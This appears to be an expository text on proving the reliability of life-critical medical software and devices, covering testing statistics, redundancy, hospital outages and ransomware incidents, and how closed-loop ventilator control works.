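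### How much testing a claim needs

If a defibrillator has probability p of failing on any one use, and uses are independent, the chance that n uses in a row succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n uses without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5 per cent, because any larger p would make such a run even less likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. A manufacturer that wants to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, fewer than one failure in 1,000 uses therefore needs about 3,000 uses without a failure.

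If a ventilator has a constant failure rate λ, the chance of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT), so T failure-free hours give a 95% upper confidence bound on λ of about 3/T. Showing a rate below one failure per million hours therefore takes about 3 million failure-free hours, or 1,000 ventilators running for 125 days. If one ventilator fails during the test and the manufacturer does not change the software, the test needs about 4.7 million hours in total.

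If the manufacturer corrects the fault, the count starts again. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a correction can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. They see no way to gain confidence in the corrected program except to run it for a long time. They accept that a small change to an isolated part of the code should not cancel years of good service, but only in designs whose parts interact in simple, well-understood ways. If every change restarts the count, a manufacturer that has 1,000 ventilators on test and changes their software every three months never reaches 3 million hours.

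The testing time needed to show very high reliability soon becomes impractical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a level typical of aircraft controls. The average wait for the first failure would be more than a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

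Extrapolating the improvement in reliability as testers find and remove faults can also require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six experimental programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a real command and control system. As the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold. Testers find the frequent faults early. The rarer ones take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error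 only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Testing may be able to establish the safety of some medical software, although these papers are often read as proof that it cannot do so for any critical software. Butler and Finelli's argument concerns rates below one failure in ten million hours. One failure per million hours is in the range they call moderate, where testing is expensive but feasible. Littlewood and Strigini also note that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk if the human activity it replaces is failure-prone. The same is true of ventilation, provided someone has measured how often staff make mistakes. Their later *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) rejects the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that others had attributed to them. What a manufacturer can show depends on the system and on how much testing it can afford.

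Computers have also made testing cheaper, because a manufacturer can run the software on many emulators at once, faster than real time. Littlewood and Strigini observe that confidence in the results then depends on whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the program that marks each result as right or wrong is correct. A simulation can also miss faults that depend on real timing, such as the one at Tyler.

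### Redundancy and common causes

Engineers often get high reliability from unreliable parts by duplicating them. Suppose either of two channels can deliver a treatment, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail on one demand in a million (0.001 × 0.001). Testing each channel 3,000 times would then seem to justify a failure rate that would otherwise take 3 million tests to show.

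Suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as a shared power supply or the same faulty update. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it happens on 0.05 × 0.001 of demands, or one in 20,000. Independent failures of both channels add less than one in a million, so the pair fails about 50 times as often as it would if all failures were independent. A third channel would not help if the same cause disables it too. Halving the shared fraction would almost halve the pair's failures.

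Two copies of the same program have the same faults, so for software the shared fraction is close to 100 per cent. One remedy is to have separate teams write different programs to the same specification. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 such programs on a million inputs. The programs failed on about 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, but they failed together much more often than independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, the next may fail on it too. In the experiments Littlewood and Strigini review, separate programs still did better than single ones, though by much less than independence would imply.

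Testing may not reveal joint failures. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000. A year of testing would most likely include no joint failure, and a tester who assumed the programs failed independently would calculate a joint failure rate about 300 times too low. Measuring that rate directly would take as many hours of testing as verifying any other failure rate of that size.

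### Filling the gap

A hardware interlock prevents a dangerous action whatever the software does, as the Therac-20's protective circuits did. A relief valve can cap the pressure in a ventilator, and the motor's limits can cap the speed of a pump. However, an interlock can only stop an action, which is not enough for a ventilator because it cannot safely stop. Interlocks can also break without anyone noticing, and they can hide software faults by blocking their effects.

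An independent monitor is a small, separate device that checks the main controller and takes over or raises an alarm when something looks wrong. It can reduce the testing needed to show that a system is reliable. Suppose a controller fails dangerously no more than once in 10,000 hours, and its monitor misses no more than one in 100 of those failures. Together they let through at most one failure per million hours. The manufacturer can support the two separate figures with about 30,000 hours of running and 300 simulated faults, instead of the 3 million hours needed to test the combined figure directly. Guidelines for UK nuclear plants took a similar approach. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993, those guidelines did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so further protection had to come from separate mechanisms.

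The monitor's benefit depends on it failing for different reasons from the controller. If one controller fault in 20 also keeps the monitor from detecting it, perhaps because both read the same loose sensor, the pair lets through about six failures per million hours. *Design for validation* recommends designs whose reliability does not depend directly on quantities that engineers cannot determine accurately, and the fraction of shared failures is often such a quantity. Giving the monitor its own sensors, its own power supply and a much simpler program makes a low fraction more believable. A monitor that shuts down a healthy ventilator also causes a failure, so it needs a safer state than "off" to switch to.

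Formal verification proves mathematically that a design or program has a stated property in every possible case, whereas testing only samples the inputs. Trying to prove that the Therac-25's beam never fires before the turntable check has run would have exposed the machine's counter fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof may contain an error, and that even a correct proof applies to a formal description of the device and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. A controller can provably follow its specification and still give the wrong treatment if the specification does not allow for a collapsed lung. In 1993 they thought no practical problem was yet simple enough for a proof to give nearly complete assurance. By 2011 the tools had improved, but they complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

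Proof is most useful for a small backup channel. Suppose a complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands, and engineers judge that there is one chance in 100 that the simple backup contains any fault. Even if a faulty backup always failed along with the complex channel, the pair would fail on average about once in 100,000 demands. This calculation does not assume that the two channels fail independently. It still relies on the engineers' one-in-100 estimate, and a mistake in a shared specification could affect both channels.

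Engineers test these protections by injecting faults. They disconnect a sensor, corrupt a value in memory or cut the power, and check whether the device detects the fault and enters its fallback mode. The 3/n rule also applies here, so 300 injected faults without a miss suggest that the device misses fewer than 1 per cent of faults like those injected. But the engineers who choose the faults may overlook the same problems as the designers; for example, nobody at AECL thought to test fast typing.

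A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a device is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and attaches tests, proofs or field records to each, so that a reviewer can see which parts rest on assumptions. Guidance from the International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC (2009), includes an annex on safety cases for medical software. The format does not make weak evidence stronger. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that combining a good development record with a long clean test justifies only a little more confidence than either alone. In 2011 they put more weight on doubt about the argument itself. If a manufacturer claims one failure in a million demands but is only 99.9 per cent sure that its reasoning is sound, the one in 1,000 chance that the reasoning is wrong can matter more than the claimed failure rate, because the true rate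 could then be far worse.

### Why tests sample emergencies least

The 3/n rule assumes that the test hours resemble the hours in which patients will use the device. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability in one environment does not predict its reliability in another. Most hours of ventilation are uneventful. Suppose 1 per cent are emergencies and the manufacturer has completed its 3 million hours without a failure. Only 30,000 of those hours were emergencies, so the bound for emergencies alone is one failure in 10,000 hours, 100 times weaker than the overall bound. Software that failed once in every 20,000 emergency hours would still have more than a one-in-five chance of passing the test.

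Aircraft engineers face a similar problem because failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so Littlewood and Strigini suggest stating reliability per flight. A manufacturer could likewise state a ventilator's reliability per emergency, or per transfer between wards, and test those situations far more often than they occur in use. If the ventilator completed 3,000 simulated emergencies without failing, the manufacturer could claim a failure rate below one in 1,000 for emergencies of that kind.

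It is difficult to choose which emergencies to test. Manufacturers cannot ethically create emergencies in patients, so they use simulators, which contain only the situations that somebody thought of. Civil engineers can test a bridge with a heavier load than it will ever carry and infer that it will survive lighter ones. The same inference is not valid for software, because specific combinations of events cause its failures, and a program that copes with a severe case may fail in a milder one. Emergencies produce unusual combinations because several alarms sound together, staff press buttons quickly, and batteries and spare equipment come into use at the same time. Software that learns from patient records also has few examples of emergencies to learn from.

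In a simulated emergency, someone must also decide what the device should have done. The answer is obvious for a disconnected tube, but when a patient's lungs and blood pressure are failing together, experienced doctors may disagree about the right setting, and testers then have no reliable way to count failures.

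## What must keep working when the hospital is in trouble

A ventilator that has passed all its maker's tests still depends on things the maker does not control, including electricity, oxygen, tubing and, for some functions, the hospital's computers. One event can remove several of these or stop many devices at once, causing a common-cause failure across the whole hospital. The table lists the usual bedside effect of each loss and the usual backup.

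| What fails | Effect at the bedside | Usual backup |
|---|---|---|
| Mains power | Ventilators and pumps switch to their own batteries; ordinary computers and scanners stop | Battery units for the first seconds, then generators |
| Network | Devices keep treating patients, but alarms may not reach the nurses' station | Alarms at the bedside, radios, messengers |
| Servers | Staff cannot see orders, allergies or results | A read-only copy of the records, paper |
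| Log-in service | Computers run but refuse staff, and electronic drug cabinets may do the same | Emergency accounts, physical keys |
| Data feeds | Results arrive late or not at all | Telephone, printed reports |
| Piped oxygen | Ventilators sound a low-pressure alarm, and many can deliver only air | Cylinders |
| Consumables (tubing, filters, pads, drugs) | The device works but cannot treat the patient | Spare stock, another model |

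The loss of a data feed can be the hardest failure to notice because the screen still looks normal. If a patient's latest potassium result never arrives, a dosing program may calculate the dose from yesterday's result.

### Power

On 28 April 2025 a blackout across Spain and Portugal cut the power for more than eight hours. *When the lights went out* (Goiana-da-Silva, Madureira-Fonseca et al., 2025) describes its effects on Portuguese hospitals, using news reports and the experience of its writers, several of whom helped run the response. Electronic records, digital prescribing and imaging systems became inaccessible within minutes. Hospitals gave priority to intensive care and life support, but five hours in, major hospitals reported dangerously low generator fuel. Failed traffic lights had jammed the roads, so fuel lorries needed police escorts. Telephone networks failed too, and for a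 time callers could not reach the emergency number. Within hours, the generators, fuel deliveries and telephones all depended on the grid, although a hospital may count them as separate safeguards.

The blackout also stopped electric water pumps, and the affected hospitals could not perform haemodialysis, which needs purified water. Generators could not run everything, so each hospital chose what to switch off. Some shut down their CT and MRI scanners without coordinating with neighbouring hospitals, and the health unit in Coimbra had to take their stroke patients.

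Goiana-da-Silva and colleagues suspect that poor maintenance had shortened the battery life of some devices. A worn battery is hard to notice while the mains supply is on. The generator may also start late. In *Challenges Associated With the Use of Electronic Health Record Systems*, a study from Ghana, a midwife describes waiting for security staff to come and turn one on. A ventilator's battery therefore has to last through the longest plausible delay before the generator starts.

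### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to millions of Windows computers running Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. The computers crashed, and technicians could not repair them over the internet, so someone had to work on each one by hand.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the effect on US hospitals from outside their networks. They were already scanning hospitals' internet addresses for signs of ransomware attacks. Every three hours, a program probed these addresses and counted how many responded. The researchers recorded an outage when a hospital's count differed from its two-week average by at least two standard deviations. A second program checked every two and a half hours whether the connections through which outside software reads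 patient records were working.

Of the 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34 per cent) had a disruption. The address scans alone found 460 of them, the record checks alone found 206, and both found 93. The small overlap suggests that each method misses many outages that the other detects. The record checks found 128 outages that day, against an average of six a day in the two weeks before. Of the disruptions found by the address scans, 58 per cent ended within six hours and 8 per cent lasted more than 48 hours.

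The researchers then tried to identify 1,098 affected services from their web pages and underlying code. They classed 239 as patient-facing, including systems for viewing scans, staff access to records, fetal monitoring and cardiac telemetry, which sends heart signals to a remote screen. Another 169 supported operations, such as staff rotas, and 58 supported research. A further 631 were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify, so the count could include a hospital just because its donations page had failed.

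The count could also be too low. The study covered only organisations that used the Epic record system and had a public connection to it, and the scans had difficulty with cloud services and anything behind a firewall. A hospital whose servers answered normally could still have had hundreds of crashed computers on its wards. Nobody confirmed the outages with clinicians, who may have found ways around them, and the study did not measure harm to patients or the behaviour of ventilators and pumps.

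Large outages have continued. In November 2026 a Microsoft failure left hundreds of NHS hospitals and general practices unable to confirm appointments or see patient information, according to The National's *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?* (2026).

### Ransomware

To contain a cyberattack, a hospital may have to switch off systems that still work. Help Net Security's *Cyberattack disrupts University of New Mexico hospitals, extortion group claims attack* (2026) reports that the university's health system detected a breach at about 11:30 on 26 October 2026. About 40 minutes later, it asked staff to shut down and unplug their computers and turn off Wi-Fi on mobile devices. The health system, which runs the state's only Level 1 trauma centre, diverted ambulances to other hospitals. It is unclear whether the attackers used ransomware, which is malicious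 software that locks computers until the victim pays, but the precautions alone were enough to disrupt care.

The attack on Synnovis shows how patients can come to harm even when every bedside device works. Synnovis tests blood and other samples for hospitals and general practices in south-east London. On 3 June 2024 the criminal group Qilin attacked it with ransomware, and its laboratories lost much of their capacity. Hospitals postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. Blood stocks also became fragile. A hospital that cannot match blood quickly gives type O, which most patients can receive, and so uses up its supply of that type.

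King's College Hospital later confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025) quotes the hospital's finding that several factors contributed, including "a long wait for a blood test result". The hospital also said it could not determine whether the attack directly affected the outcome, according to The Record's *Ransomware attack continues to disrupt healthcare in London nearly two years later* (2026). This finding is weaker than some headlines suggested, but a stronger one may not be possible in a complex case.

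The count of lesser injuries is also unsettled. Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* (January 2025) gave two severe cases, 11 moderate ones and more than 120 of low harm. The BBC cites later figures of one severe case, 14 moderate ones and 170 in all. Saif Abed, a cyber security expert, argues in Digital Health's *Cyber security expert calls for public inquiry into Synnovis attack* that the numbers are too low and that no standard method was used to produce them.

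Recovery took longer than the official dates suggest. NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025) states that services were fully restored by December 2024. The Record found that one mental health trust, South London and Maudsley, was still working on paper more than 18 months after the attack. By January 2026 the trust estimated that it had been late entering 161,560 laboratory reports into patients' records, and it had logged 122 safety incidents involving wrong, missing or delayed results.

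Better evidence on deaths comes from the United States. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2026), Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay linked data on ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Deaths in hospital rose by 34–38 per cent among patients already admitted when an attack began, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

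An earlier version, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?*, describes 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The researchers compared patients who were in an attacked hospital on the day of the attack with patients whose stays had ended in the previous five weeks. They then subtracted the same difference at hospitals that had not been attacked, because patients with long stays are more likely to be in hospital on any given day and tend to be sicker. The increase in the death rate was 0.77 percentage points compared with other hospitals in the same state (P = 0.07) and 1.2 points compared with hospitals attacked later, or roughly one extra death for every 80 to 130 patients.

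The increase was larger, at 1.3 to 1.9 points, in the 31 attacks where news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care. This pattern fits the idea that system outages caused the deaths, although insurance claims don't show which systems were down. Payments for outpatient imaging fell by 44 per cent in the first week, so delayed scans are one possible cause.

The earlier version found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. The attacks may have hastened deaths by only days or weeks, or hospitals may have been slower to move dying patients to hospices. The estimate may also be too imprecise to show a rise.

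Neighbouring hospitals absorb most of the displaced patients. During a month-long attack in 2021, two nearby emergency departments had more patients, longer waits and more stroke cases, according to a study summarised by the American Hospital Association (2023). McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths at neighbouring hospitals, which suggests many can cope for a few weeks.

### Equipment in a surge

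In a surge, a hospital may run short of equipment even if all of it works. In the spring of 2020, many hospitals had, or expected to have, more COVID-19 patients who needed ventilation than ventilators. They turned to anaesthesia machines and to breathing devices designed for home use.

These substitutes lacked some of the safeguards of an intensive care ventilator. Manufacturers design anaesthesia machines for operations lasting hours, with an anaesthetist in the room throughout. Staff must replace the chemical that absorbs carbon dioxide from the patient's recirculated breath, and must ventilate the patient another way during the machine's regular self-tests. Some home devices have no alarm for a disconnected tube. Staff shortages made these gaps more dangerous, because one nurse often had to watch many more patients than usual.

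On 24 March 2020 FDA issued an emergency authorisation for ventilators, modified anaesthesia machines and modified breathing devices. Such an authorisation requires only reason to believe that a product may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks. A separate FDA policy that month let manufacturers change the hardware and software of cleared ventilators without a new notification, for example so that staff could adjust them from outside the room. This was probably the right decision, since some patients would otherwise have had no ventilator. But every software change restarts the count of failure-free hours, and these changes came when the machines were in heaviest use.

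Some clinicians connected two patients to one ventilator with a splitter in the tubing, and the FDA authorised one such splitter in the same week. The Society of Critical Care Medicine and other professional bodies advised against the practice. More air flows to the patient with the more flexible lungs, and the ventilator measures only the total, so its alarm may not sound when the other patient receives too little.

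Stockpiled machines can also fail when they are needed. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said in March 2020 that 170 ventilators from the federal stockpile did not work when they arrived and that a local company was repairing them.

More ventilators do not help if the oxygen supply is inadequate. Hospitals usually store oxygen as a liquid and pass it through vaporisers that warm it into gas. If patients draw too much, ice builds up on the vaporisers and the pressure can fall throughout the pipes. Watford General Hospital in England declared a critical incident over its oxygen system on 4 April 2020. That month NHS England allowed hospitals to lower the usual target for blood oxygen from 94–98 per cent to 92–96 per cent. In April 2021 a leak at a hospital in Nashik, India, interrupted the supply for about half an hour, and at least 22 patients died.

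Oxygen cylinders provide only a short backup. A common portable size holds about 680 litres, which lasts 68 minutes for a ventilator using 10 litres a minute. High-flow oxygen through the nose can use 60 litres a minute, which empties the same cylinder in 11 minutes. Twenty patients on high-flow oxygen at that rate would need more than 100 cylinders an hour.

Closed-loop oxygen control could make an oxygen shortage worse. If the supply pressure drops and patients' blood oxygen falls, every controller on the ward turns up the oxygen at the same time. Staff would need a quick way to lower all the blood oxygen targets at once.

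### Defibrillators that fail on demand

A public defibrillator works without mains power or a network, but it needs a charged battery and usable pads. If it fails, a delay of a few minutes can reduce the patient's chance of survival. *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* cites a study in Las Vegas casinos in which 74 per cent of patients survived when the first shock came within three minutes of a witnessed collapse, and 49 per cent when it came later.

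*Analysis of automated external defibrillator device failures* (DeLuca, Simpson and colleagues, 2012) reviewed reports to the FDA from 1993 to 2008 in which a patient had died. It found 1,150 failed defibrillation attempts. In 524 of these the device did not deliver a shock it had recommended, in 252 it did not finish analysing the heart rhythm, and in 37 it never switched on. Pads and connectors caused 23.7 per cent of the failures and battery or power problems 23.2 per cent, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Study*. These shares are rough, because the first two reviewers agreed on the likeliest cause in only 56 per cent of reports. Like recall records, the reports leave out successful uses, so they cannot be used to calculate the probability of failure on demand.

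Kim, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in maintenance status and usability of public automated external defibrillators*, analysed 23,619 inspections in Seoul between 2013 and 2017. The device was not ready for use in 15.4 per cent of them, about 40 times the one-in-270 chance of a broken component in the earlier example of monthly checks. Most of the unready devices had invalid pads, generally past their expiry date, and some of these might still have worked. About 3 per cent of all the devices had a malfunction, and a similar share had a bad battery. Many others were behind locked doors at night, and in all 44 per cent were not usable around the clock.

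The self-test does not solve this problem because the pads are a separate part, and someone has to read their printed expiry date. Kim and colleagues note that donors often pay for a defibrillator but not for replacement pads. The manufacturer HeartSine puts the battery and pads in a single pack, so the owner has only one item to replace. HeartSine's *Field Safety Notices* (2025) warn that people sometimes insert the pack incorrectly. The device may then keep prompting the user to attach pads that are already on the patient's chest, or fail to switch on.

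Self-tests can miss faults in the device itself. ECRI's *Physio-Control—LIFEPAK 1000 Automatic External Defibrillators* (2017) describes 34 reports of this model shutting down during treatment because of an intermittent connection at the battery contacts. Stryker's *Updated HeartSine Field Action* (2026) says some HeartSine devices were shipped without instructions for a quarterly check that can reveal a failure of the voice prompts. Stryker knew of no injuries from the omission.

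The best backup is a second defibrillator. Cardiovascular Business reports that backup devices delivered shocks in 13 per cent of the failures. But in one case described in the Sudden Cardiac Arrest Foundation's *Portable defibrillators need regular maintenance to prevent failures*, fetching one took nine minutes, and the patient died.

### Design rules and their costs

Life support should run without a network. A ventilator or pump should hold its own settings, limits and alarms, so that staff can unplug every computer on the ward without affecting treatment. Manufacturers can do this fairly cheaply, but it doesn't preserve supervision. If a nurse watches several rooms from a central screen, losing the network lengthens the takeover time for every patient at once. The hospital then needs more staff on the ward, probably when it is already short of them.

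A device that restarts after a fault should also return to its last known good settings, since a nurse with five alarms sounding has no time to re-enter them. These settings can be wrong if the patient's condition has changed or staff have moved the machine to another patient. The device should therefore show how old they are and ask staff to confirm them while treatment continues. In a closed-loop device, the most recent command may have been a response to the faulty sensor that caused the shutdown. An average of its commands from before the fault is usually safer, but it may be too low for a patient who really was deteriorating.

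When power or computing capacity runs short, functions should stop in a planned order, with reporting and remote displays first and breathing support last. The stroke patients sent to Coimbra show why neighbouring hospitals need to agree on the order. The main difficulty is testing, because ten functions that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations. Staff may also not know which functions they still have. A few fixed, clearly named stages are easier to test and teach, although a hospital may then lose a function it could have kept.

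Hospitals also need paper procedures that staff have practised. In a Black Book Research survey of 284 people who buy cyber security for European hospitals, only a quarter reported a full clinical downtime drill in the past year. ITPro's *Hospital cyber attacks are increasingly hitting patient care* (2026) reports that 59 per cent were confident their hospital could operate safely for 24 hours without its main record system, but only 14 per cent were confident it could do so for 72 hours. The survey is commercial, and confidence is a poor measure of performance. Still, *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts the average downtime after a successful attack at more than 24 days.

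*Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology* warns that when staff switch to paper during downtime, they lose electronic checks on patients' identity and copy more by hand. They must then reconcile the paper with the electronic record, which doctors and nurses interviewed for *Understanding Antecedents of Nurses' and Physicians' Workaround Behavior Regarding Hospital Information Systems* described doing after their shifts had ended. Downtime drills take staff away from patients, but they are a safe way to find out that a ward has no printed drug charts.

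Manufacturers should release updates in stages. CrowdStrike sent its faulty update to all its customers' affected computers at once. If the company had sent it to 1 per cent of them and waited an hour, it would very likely have seen the crashes and stopped. Staged releases can still miss rarer faults. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault that affects one computer in 10,000, a manufacturer would have to test the update on about 30,000 computers. The main objection to releasing in stages is that criminals can study a security fix and attack whoever has not yet installed it, so each day of delay adds risk. A hospital can reduce both risks by updating its main machines promptly and its spares a few days later, though nurses may then have to use ventilators running two versions of the software.

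## How automated life support works

A ventilator with power, oxygen and intact tubing can still give the wrong treatment if its settings are wrong. On most ventilators, staff choose the settings and change them every few hours. In a closed-loop device, software changes the settings, sometimes with every breath, so a wrong setting can affect the patient before anyone has seen it.

### The control cycle

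FDA's 2023 guidance refers manufacturers throughout to IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for closed-loop medical devices, and both describe the same cycle. A sensor measures something about the patient. A control algorithm compares the measurement with a target and computes a new dose, which an actuator, such as a pump or a gas blender, delivers. The patient's body responds, and the sensor measures again. A disturbance is anything other than the dose that changes the patient's condition, such as a worsening infection, a new drug or a nurse turning the patient over.

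Every part of the cycle adds some error or delay. The sensor often measures a stand-in for what doctors care about. To track the oxygen saturation of arterial blood, for example, a continuous controller usually has to rely on a probe that estimates it through the skin of a finger. The actuator may respond late or reach its maximum. The patient's body also takes time to respond, and a controller that ignores this delay will keep raising the dose while the last increase is still taking effect, then overshoot and have to reverse. Von Platen and colleagues describe a 1978 experiment on dogs in which a slow blood sensor made the controller swing back and forth like this.

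A controller has to bring the patient to a target when someone switches it on or changes the target, and bring the patient back after a disturbance. The second job is the one that matters in an emergency. Von Platen and colleagues also consider it more important because targets seldom change in practice. Yet they found that researchers had seldom tested oxygen controllers against disturbances, and had mostly compared how long patients stayed in the target range under automatic and manual control.

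### Rules for choosing the dose

The most common control rule in industry is the proportional-integral-derivative rule, or PID. Let e be the error, which is the target minus the measurement. The dose u is then

u = u₀ + Kp × e + Ki × ∫e dt + Kd × de/dt

where u₀ is the starting dose and Kp, Ki and Kd are constants that engineers choose. The first term after u₀ responds to the present error, the second to the error that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing.

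Suppose a patient is breathing 40 per cent oxygen. The target saturation is 94 per cent and the probe reads 90, so the error is 4. With Kp at 1, the proportional term adds 4 points of oxygen. If the error has stayed at 4 for three minutes, the integral is 12, and with Ki at 0.5 it adds 6 points. If the saturation is now falling by one point a minute, the error is growing at the same rate, and with Kd at 2 the derivative term adds 2 points. The controller therefore sets the oxygen to 52 per cent.

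The proportional term shrinks to zero as the patient reaches the target, so without the integral term, a patient who permanently needs extra oxygen would always remain slightly below it. But if the oxygen is already at 100 per cent and the saturation is still low, the integral keeps growing even though the controller cannot deliver any more oxygen. When the patient recovers, the controller continues to deliver too much oxygen until the integral has run down. Engineers usually prevent this by pausing the integral whenever the actuator is at its limit. A twitching finger can disrupt the derivative term, because the movement can look like a very fast change in saturation.

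According to von Platen and colleagues, fixed constants have to be tuned to each patient. An adaptive controller adjusts its own constants as the patient changes, which requires a mathematical model of the patient. Model predictive control uses such a model to calculate how the patient would respond to various doses over the coming minutes or hours. It picks the best plan, delivers only the first step, and recalculates with the next measurement. This is useful when a drug acts slowly. Insulin, for example, keeps lowering blood sugar long after the pump has stopped, so a controller that used only the current reading would tend to give too much. *Feasibility of fully automated closed-loop glucose control using continuous subcutaneous glucose measurements* describes a system for critically ill patients that combines a glucose sensor under the skin, a predictive algorithm on a laptop and two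 syringe pumps. The main weakness of model predictive control is that its predictions are only as good as the model.

A rule-based controller follows a table or a list of if-then rules, often taken from clinical guidelines. Doctors can read and debate the rules. In a version called fuzzy control, the categories overlap, so an oxygen saturation of 89 per cent might count partly as "low" and partly as "very low", and the dose changes smoothly between the two. FDA warns that the evidence for a guideline may not apply to software that follows it. Suppose a trial showed that nurses could safely raise a drug's dose by one step an hour while the patient's blood pressure was low. A controller that applies the same rule every five minutes can raise the dose by twelve steps in that hour, before the first step has had its full effect, and the trial did not show that this is safe.

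A learned controller gets its rule from data. Developers may train it on records of what clinicians did, or have it try doses on simulated patients and reward good results. It may pick up patterns that no one thought to write down. The learned rule is usually a large set of numbers that nobody can read as rules, so developers have to rely mainly on testing to show what the controller does.

### An automated ventilator mode

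INTELLiVENT-ASV is a mode on intensive care ventilators made by the Swiss company Hamilton Medical. It combines a calculation based on a model of breathing with fixed rules. The mode is not available in the US and some other markets, according to Hamilton Medical's *How ASV works*.

According to Hamilton Medical's *Operator's Manual INTELLiVENT-ASV* (2024), staff first enter the patient's height and sex, from which the ventilator computes a predicted body weight. If the patient has severe lung injury, a brain injury or chronically high carbon dioxide, they select that too. They then check the target ranges for blood oxygen saturation and for the carbon dioxide in exhaled breath, and set alarms and limits. They choose automatic or manual control separately for the total volume of air per minute, the oxygen concentration and the end-expiratory pressure, which the ventilator keeps in the lungs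 between breaths so that the air sacs don't collapse.

In adaptive support ventilation (ASV), the ventilator starts from a target volume of air per minute, normally about 6 litres for an adult with a predicted weight of 60 kg. It could deliver this as 15 breaths of 400 ml or 30 breaths of 200 ml, but about 130 ml of each breath fills the airways without reaching the air sacs. The slower pattern therefore delivers about 4 litres of useful air a minute and the faster one about 2. Very large breaths, however, can injure the lungs. The ventilator computes the combination of breathing rate and breath size that would take the least work to breathe, assuming that an unaided patient would choose the same one. Hamilton Medical's *ASV quick guide* (2024) gives 15 breaths of 400 ml as its example for 6 litres.

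The ventilator sets the size and rate of breaths according to how quickly the lungs empty, which it estimates at each breath. Stiff lungs empty fast and get smaller, quicker breaths, while lungs with narrowed airways empty slowly and get larger, slower ones. Safety rules exclude breaths that are too large, too small or too close together. The pressure limit set by staff can also affect breath size. *A pilot prospective study on closed loop controlled ventilation and oxygenation*, a study in children, notes that some earlier studies reported large breaths when staff had set a very permissive limit.

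A second controller calculates how much air the patient needs in total. If the patient makes no effort to breathe, it raises the volume when the exhaled carbon dioxide is above its target and lowers it when the carbon dioxide is below. Once the patient has taken five breaths in a row unaided, the controller mainly uses the breathing rate instead. At the normal volume of air, the acceptable rate is between 2 and 10 breaths a minute above the one it has computed. A faster rate suggests the patient is tiring, so the controller gives more support, and if the rate is slower, it gives less. If the carbon dioxide rises more than 3 mmHg above its upper limit, the controller returns to using carbon dioxide. For patients with brain injuries it always uses carbon dioxide, because a high level can raise the pressure inside the skull.

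A third controller adjusts the oxygen and end-expiratory pressure to keep the blood oxygen saturation within its range. When the patient needs more help, it raises both together, following a published treatment table for injured lungs. When the patient improves, it lowers the oxygen first and keeps the pressure up longer so that the air sacs stay open.

| Setting | Fastest automatic change | Automatic range |
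|---|---|---|
| Volume of air per minute | 1 per cent per breath | 70–200 per cent of normal |
| Oxygen, rising | One tenth of the current value every 30 seconds | Up to 100 per cent |
| Oxygen, falling | One twentieth of the current value every minute | Down to 21 per cent, or a floor of up to 30 per cent |
| End-expiratory pressure | 1 cmH₂O every 6 minutes | 5–24 cmH₂O, with a default ceiling of 15 |

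At these speeds the oxygen can rise from 40 to 100 per cent in five minutes, but it takes about 18 minutes to come back down. If the saturation becomes critically low, the ventilator skips the steps and sets the oxygen to 100 per cent at once.

Hospitals can narrow the ranges. The protocol for *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, a clinical trial, limits end-expiratory pressure to 5–12 cmH₂O and keeps oxygen at 30 per cent or above.

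### Testing whether the patient can breathe alone

Staff want to take patients off the ventilator as soon as they can breathe unaided. The usual test is a spontaneous breathing trial, in which staff reduce the machine's help for a while and watch how the patient copes. INTELLiVENT-ASV can run these trials automatically, but this function and the preparation for it are both off by default.

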